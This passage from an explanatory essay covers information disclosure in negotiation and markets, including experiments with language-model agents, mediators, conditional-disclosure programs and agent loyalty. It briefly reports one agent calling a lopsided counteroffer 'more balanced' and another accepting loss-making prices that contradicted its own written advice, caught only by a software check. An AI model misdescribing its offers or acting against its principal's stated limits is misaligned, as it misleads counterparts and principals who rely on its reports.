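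Finally, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. If they go on paying 250 for any camera whose seller keeps quiet, only sellers with qualities 3 and 4 will disclose them, and buyers of the other cameras will overpay by 100 dollars on average. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory. People disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many of the people they dealt with were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) notes that this happened even when participants switched roles, so people could make this mistake just after withholding bad news themselves.

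Language models may not be much warier. In the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, uninformed agents tended to trust counterparties that knew more than they did. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where buyers couldn't prove their demand, those with low demand revealed it truthfully slightly more often than those with high demand (52 per cent against 48). The direction fits the theory, since a low-demand buyer has reason to tell the seller, but the gap is small and the labels come from another language model.

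Governments can make disclosure compulsory. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that makers of healthy foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily while makers of unhealthy ones often don't, and that mandatory labels shift demand and leave people better off. It warns that AI developers can be just as selective in model cards, the documents that describe their models. Firms depend on these when choosing an agent to negotiate for them.

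A warranty can take the place of proof. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models a market in which sellers can back a claim of high quality with a warranty, and buyers can challenge a product that falls short. If buyers make the best use of warranties, they refuse any claim of high quality without one, and sellers have no reason to lie. In the camera example, a seller who passes off quality 1 as quality 4 gains 300 dollars, so a penalty above 300 dollars would deter the lie if buyers always noticed it and always won their challenges. A warranty works for a camera because the buyer eventually finds out how good it is. It can't work for a reservation price, because nothing that happens after a sale shows how much more the buyer would have paid.

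### When the secret is a buyer's limit

A seller wants buyers to know that its camera is good, but a buyer with a high limit doesn't want to prove how much she would pay. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 400 dollars, and three in ten buyers would pay up to 1,000 while the rest would pay up to 600. The seller asks everyone for 600, because that earns 200 per buyer, while asking 1,000 would earn an average of 180. The buyers with the higher limit each gain 400. Now suppose buyers can prove their limits if they choose. If those with a limit of 600 do so, the seller concludes that anyone who stays quiet would pay 1,000 and charges that price. The high-limit buyers lose their 400, and the others still pay 600, so they are no better off.

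Other results are possible. If all the buyers keep quiet, nothing changes. If half of them would pay 1,000, the seller asks for 1,000 to begin with, and proof lets the other half, who would not have bought at that price, buy at 600.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies the general case, in which one party has private information and the other would use full knowledge of it to leave that party with the bare minimum. It finds that the informed party can end up worse off in some equilibria than if it could prove nothing. In others, the informed party does about as well as if an intermediary had chosen what to disclose for its benefit. A tool that lets shoppers certify their budgets could therefore help or hurt them, depending on what sellers come to expect.

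An informed party can also choose which truths to tell, and a rule against lying would not stop this. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who always picks the option with the best guaranteed result. Her opponent truthfully commits to what it will do if she goes left. This gets her to go left instead of right, and the opponent earns 3 instead of 2.

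### Disclosing only on a guarantee

A party might reveal a secret if it could be sure how the other side would use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how computer programs could in principle give that assurance.

Their example is a dispute between two countries, and the figures from the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100 fit it. A strong rival expects 60 from fighting. The other side thinks the rival is probably weak and offers 30, so a strong rival fights. It would like to let inspectors confirm its strength, but suppose they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and a surprise attack there would reduce its payoff by 15. An offer of 60 after the inspection would then be worth only 45, less than it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war even though it could have proved its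 strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) stress this point in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, because the unravelling argument might suggest that being able to reveal a secret is enough to avoid war.

With conditional disclosure, the two sides would proceed as follows:

1. Each side, knowing its own secret, submits a program to act for it. Each program can examine the other one.
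2. A program discloses its side's secret only if the other program would disclose too and would then carry out an agreed settlement.
3. Once both have disclosed, the programs carry out the settlement that fits the facts. For example, a strong rival might get 70 and a weak one 30, with no attack on the weak point in either case.
4. If one side submits a program that would do anything else, the other program tells it nothing and does whatever leaves that side worst off.

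A strong rival then gets 70 instead of 60, and the other side gets 30 from it instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be under the punishment. That includes outcomes in which every worthwhile deal is made. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns parties who can lie about their values, and here every disclosure is true.

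One difficulty is that each program's choice depends on what the other will do. The simplest solution is for a program to cooperate only with an exact list of approved programs, but then two sides that wrote slightly different code would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead have each program simulate the others, with a small probability ε at each level of simulation that it cooperates unconditionally. A shared random signal makes the programs do this at the same moment, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. A program must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and cheat in the real game. Cheats can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but they gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent.

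Making such promises believable between real systems is harder. Readable code isn't enough, because a side could show one program and run another. The code may also contain the secret, so a counterparty could read the secret there without disclosing anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. They also suggest a sealed environment in which copies of the agents inspect each other's full code and report only the permitted results. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

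Cryptography could provide part of the remedy. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) compares a commitment scheme to a sealed envelope. The receiver can't see the message until the sender opens it, and the sender can't change it in the meantime. But the scheme doesn't guarantee that the message is true. A buyer whose limit is 1,000 dollars can commit to a false limit of 700 and later prove that she never changed it.

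If the agent is a neural network, its promises may be spread across its weights, where nobody can read them. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers do, would then have to show how the agent will behave in every situation the promise covers. The methods that extracted a single planted secret from a model are far from able to do this. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers deliberately coordinate. They present the scheme as an ideal standard and say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet its requirements.

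Even a perfect version of the scheme would have trouble with haggling, because inspectors can't check the most a person would pay. The programs could at best verify the limit in an agent's instructions, and the person who wrote them could have put in a lower one. The scheme therefore suits secrets that leave physical or documentary evidence, such as an army's tanks or a firm's costs, much better than a shopper's budget.

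### Telling both sides more

Instead of waiting for the parties to disclose, whoever runs a market could decide what each of them learns. Erdogan and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested such information policies on ten recent models. Two or more copies of the same model dealt with each other, each under instructions to maximise its own gain, in three settings:

- In trade, two agents swapped units of two goods over up to eight messages.
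- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item.
- In auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, with no chance to revise it.

The researchers compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the coarse level, traders also learned which good the other side preferred, bargainers learned whether any price would suit both, and auction participants learned the ranking of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. At the full level, everyone learned the exact figures. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the agents achieved.

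| Setting | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

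In trade, full disclosure mostly helped models that had done badly without it. Models that had already found nearly all the gains did worse with disclosure and made more of what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but lower the other side's gain and the total.

In one of the study's markets, for example, agent A has three units of good X and one of good Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has one X and three Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300. If A counters by offering only one X for the three Y, A gains 120 and B gains 80. B still has reason to accept, but the total falls to 200 because two units of X stay with the agent that values them less. A can work out that B would gain from this lopsided swap if it knows B's exact values, but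 not if it knows only that B prefers X.

In the markets where B had more scope for extractive counteroffers, full disclosure raised the number GPT-6 Sol made from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum, and A's fell by 22.5. Such offers don't always reduce the combined gain, however. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them under full disclosure but still realised more of the possible gains, and Claude Sonnet 5 found trades that left both sides better off.

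The auctions failed for the simpler reason that agents held out for too much when they knew the exact figures. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer. If they know only the rankings, the seller might ask 55 and the buyer bid 75, so they trade. If both know the exact figures, the seller might ask 80 and the buyer bid 50, and they lose a trade that would have given them a gain of 50 to share. Under full disclosure, sellers' agents asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers' agents bid further below their values with nine of the ten. The prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, so nearly all of the loss came from pairs that should have traded but held out for too much. All six combinations of different models that the researchers tried also realised smaller gains in auctions under full disclosure.

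In bargaining, full disclosure often produced more deals but less even splits. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent. The researchers scored each agreement at four times the product of the two sides' shares, so an even split scores 1. GPT-5.1's average score among its agreements fell from 0.84 (a split of about 70 to 30) to 0.24 (about 94 to 6). Several models scored higher with more messages. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

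The effect also depended on who moved first. When the seller made the offer and the buyer could only accept or refuse, giving exact figures to the seller alone raised the seller's gain with all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge either had no effect on the seller's gain or reduced it with nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or refuse has little use for knowing how much more it could have asked. The order of moves may partly explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether knowledge helps a negotiator.

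Coarse information clearly works better in such markets because agents learn that a good deal exists but not how far they can push. It is not enough when deals are hard to find. When the researchers raised the number of goods in trade from two to ten, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure with nine models and made almost no difference with the tenth. When different models bargained over a small surplus, full disclosure raised the average score for every pair. If only a narrow range of prices suits both sides, each needs fairly exact information to find it, and they then have little left to fight over.

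These markets are small and simple, with only 15 pairs of costs and values in bargaining, and the researchers set the models to low reasoning effort. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. Still, the results are good evidence against a general rule that agents should share everything. The researchers knew every value because they had invented them, but a real platform that wanted to publish only rankings would first have to collect the exact figures, which would make it the best-informed party in the market.

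### Mediators and truthful rules

A mediator can use exact values without passing them on. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 30 of the trading markets by adding a third copy of the model, instructed to maximise the two sides' total gains. It proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or refused. Given exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum with all four models tested. Without them, it did worse than direct negotiation, because the agents could learn about each other by talking and the mediator could not. The mediator also had a different goal and rules from the negotiators, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from keeping the values from them.

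This mediator received the true values from the researchers, whereas a real one has to ask the buyer and seller for them. Suppose a buyer would pay 1,000 dollars, the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 400 to 1,000, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits they report. If both are honest, they always trade and each gains 150 dollars on average. If the buyer reports 800 instead, one deal in three fails, but she pays less in the others and her average gain rises to 200. The seller's average gain falls to 67, and their combined gain falls by 33.

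The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by using a different rule. By the revelation principle, a rule that makes honesty each side's best policy can match the result of any bargaining procedure. For limits between 0 and 1,000, one such rule lets the parties trade only if the buyer's reported limit v is at least 250 above the seller's reported limit c, and sets the price at (v + c)/3 + 167. This produces the same trades at the same prices as the equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure.

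But the mediator also loses the same deals, such as one between a buyer who would pay up to 600 and a seller who would accept as little as 400, even though it knows that both would accept 500. If it completed such deals, people with more to gain would start to understate how much. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every rule a mediator could follow, so a cleverer AI mediator would face the same problem. To save these deals, it needs verified price limits, an outside subsidy or more competition.

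An auction with several buyers makes it easier to get honest bids. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a buyer's bid decides only whether she wins, so she does best to bid the most she is willing to pay. If three buyers would pay at most $1,000, $800 and $600, the first wins, pays $800 and gains $200. The remaining loss comes from the seller, who may set a minimum price above the lowest it would accept and so sometimes fail to sell.

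Language models don't always follow the logic of such rules. *InfoBid* (2025) tested them in auctions where bidders do best by bidding their own estimate of the item's value. The models did this when the information was complete and clear. When some bidders learned more than others, many models changed their estimates to match an average value they had been told about, and bid that.

Both the auction and the mediator also depend on the operator following its announced rule. An auctioneer that sees a bid of 1,000 could invent a rival bid of 990. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) offers a cryptographic solution. The operator commits to a rule in advance, possibly without publishing it, and the participants find out if it later departs from that rule. However, a platform could still use what it learned about a bidder when it runs next month's sale.

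### An agent of one's own

A shopper who can't keep a seller from using AI might use an AI agent herself. It can compare prices, remember past offers and question dubious claims. In one trade between two GPT-5.1 agents under full disclosure, one called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 27 to 93 per cent. The other objected, and they agreed on a more even split. The objecting agent could calculate the shares because it had both sides' values, which a shopper's agent usually won't have.

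An agent can offset the other side's advantage only if it is about as good as the agent it faces. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice, so a shopper with a weaker agent may feel protected while getting a bad deal. Agents also make mistakes about their own price limits. In the bargaining experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of the 180 negotiations without full disclosure, and in 11 of those cases it recommended refusing in its own written explanation. A simple software check blocked all of these attempts.

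A buyer can also keep her true limit from her agent. If she would pay 1,000 dollars but tells it 800, nobody can coax the higher figure out of it, and a store that hosts the agent can't read it. The drawback is that the agent will refuse a seller who needs 850, so she can lose a deal she would have accepted, just as she can when she understates her limit to a mediator. She could save that deal by having the agent ask her before it walks away. But if agents regularly return with more money after asking, sellers will learn to hold out for the higher offer.

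A duty of loyalty addresses the risk that an agent may not really be working for the person it claims to serve. Lawyers and doctors owe such duties to their clients and patients. If a store's AI assistant claims to advise customers, a similar duty could forbid it to pass a shopper's stated budget to the store's pricing software. Courts would have to enforce the duty against the operator, and the shopper would have to find out that something was wrong. The duty also protects only the party the agent represents, so a seller's loyal agent that learns the most a buyer would pay will still use that information.

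If every buyer and seller had an equally good and loyal agent that kept their secrets, neither side would have an informational advantage. But each would still know things the other didn't, as in the bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, so some worthwhile deals would fail.

### A worse share or a lost deal

Measures that protect someone's share of the surplus often hide information, and hidden information makes deals fail. The table shows which harm each remedy addresses.

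| Remedy | Effect on a worse share | Effect on lost deals |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or warranty of quality | Keeps buyers from overpaying | Lets owners of good products sell |
| Proof of a buyer's limit | Can make it worse | Can save sales to buyers with low limits |
| Conditional disclosure | Depends on the settlement agreed | Could in theory prevent them all |
| Exact figures for both sides | Often less even in short bargaining | Fewer when deals are hard to find, more in one-shot auctions |
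| Coarse information | Hides how far each side can push | Shows that a deal is possible |
| Mediator with a truthful rule | Depends on the rule | Some remain unless it can verify limits |
| Own agent, loyalty, a hidden limit | Protects the principal | Can cause more of them |
| Limits on the data a seller may use | Stops prices based on that data | Can cost some buyers a discount they needed |

Only proof of quality clearly helps with both, and it works because the honest seller and the buyer want the same fact known. For secrets about limits, the right remedy depends on how much harm a failed deal would do. A shopper can usually buy the camera somewhere else, so it makes sense for her to guard her limit and accept that some purchases will fall through. Two states on the verge of war can't settle their dispute with anyone else. For them, a settlement that gives one side a poor share may be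 much better than none, so it is worth taking some risk with their secrets to get it.
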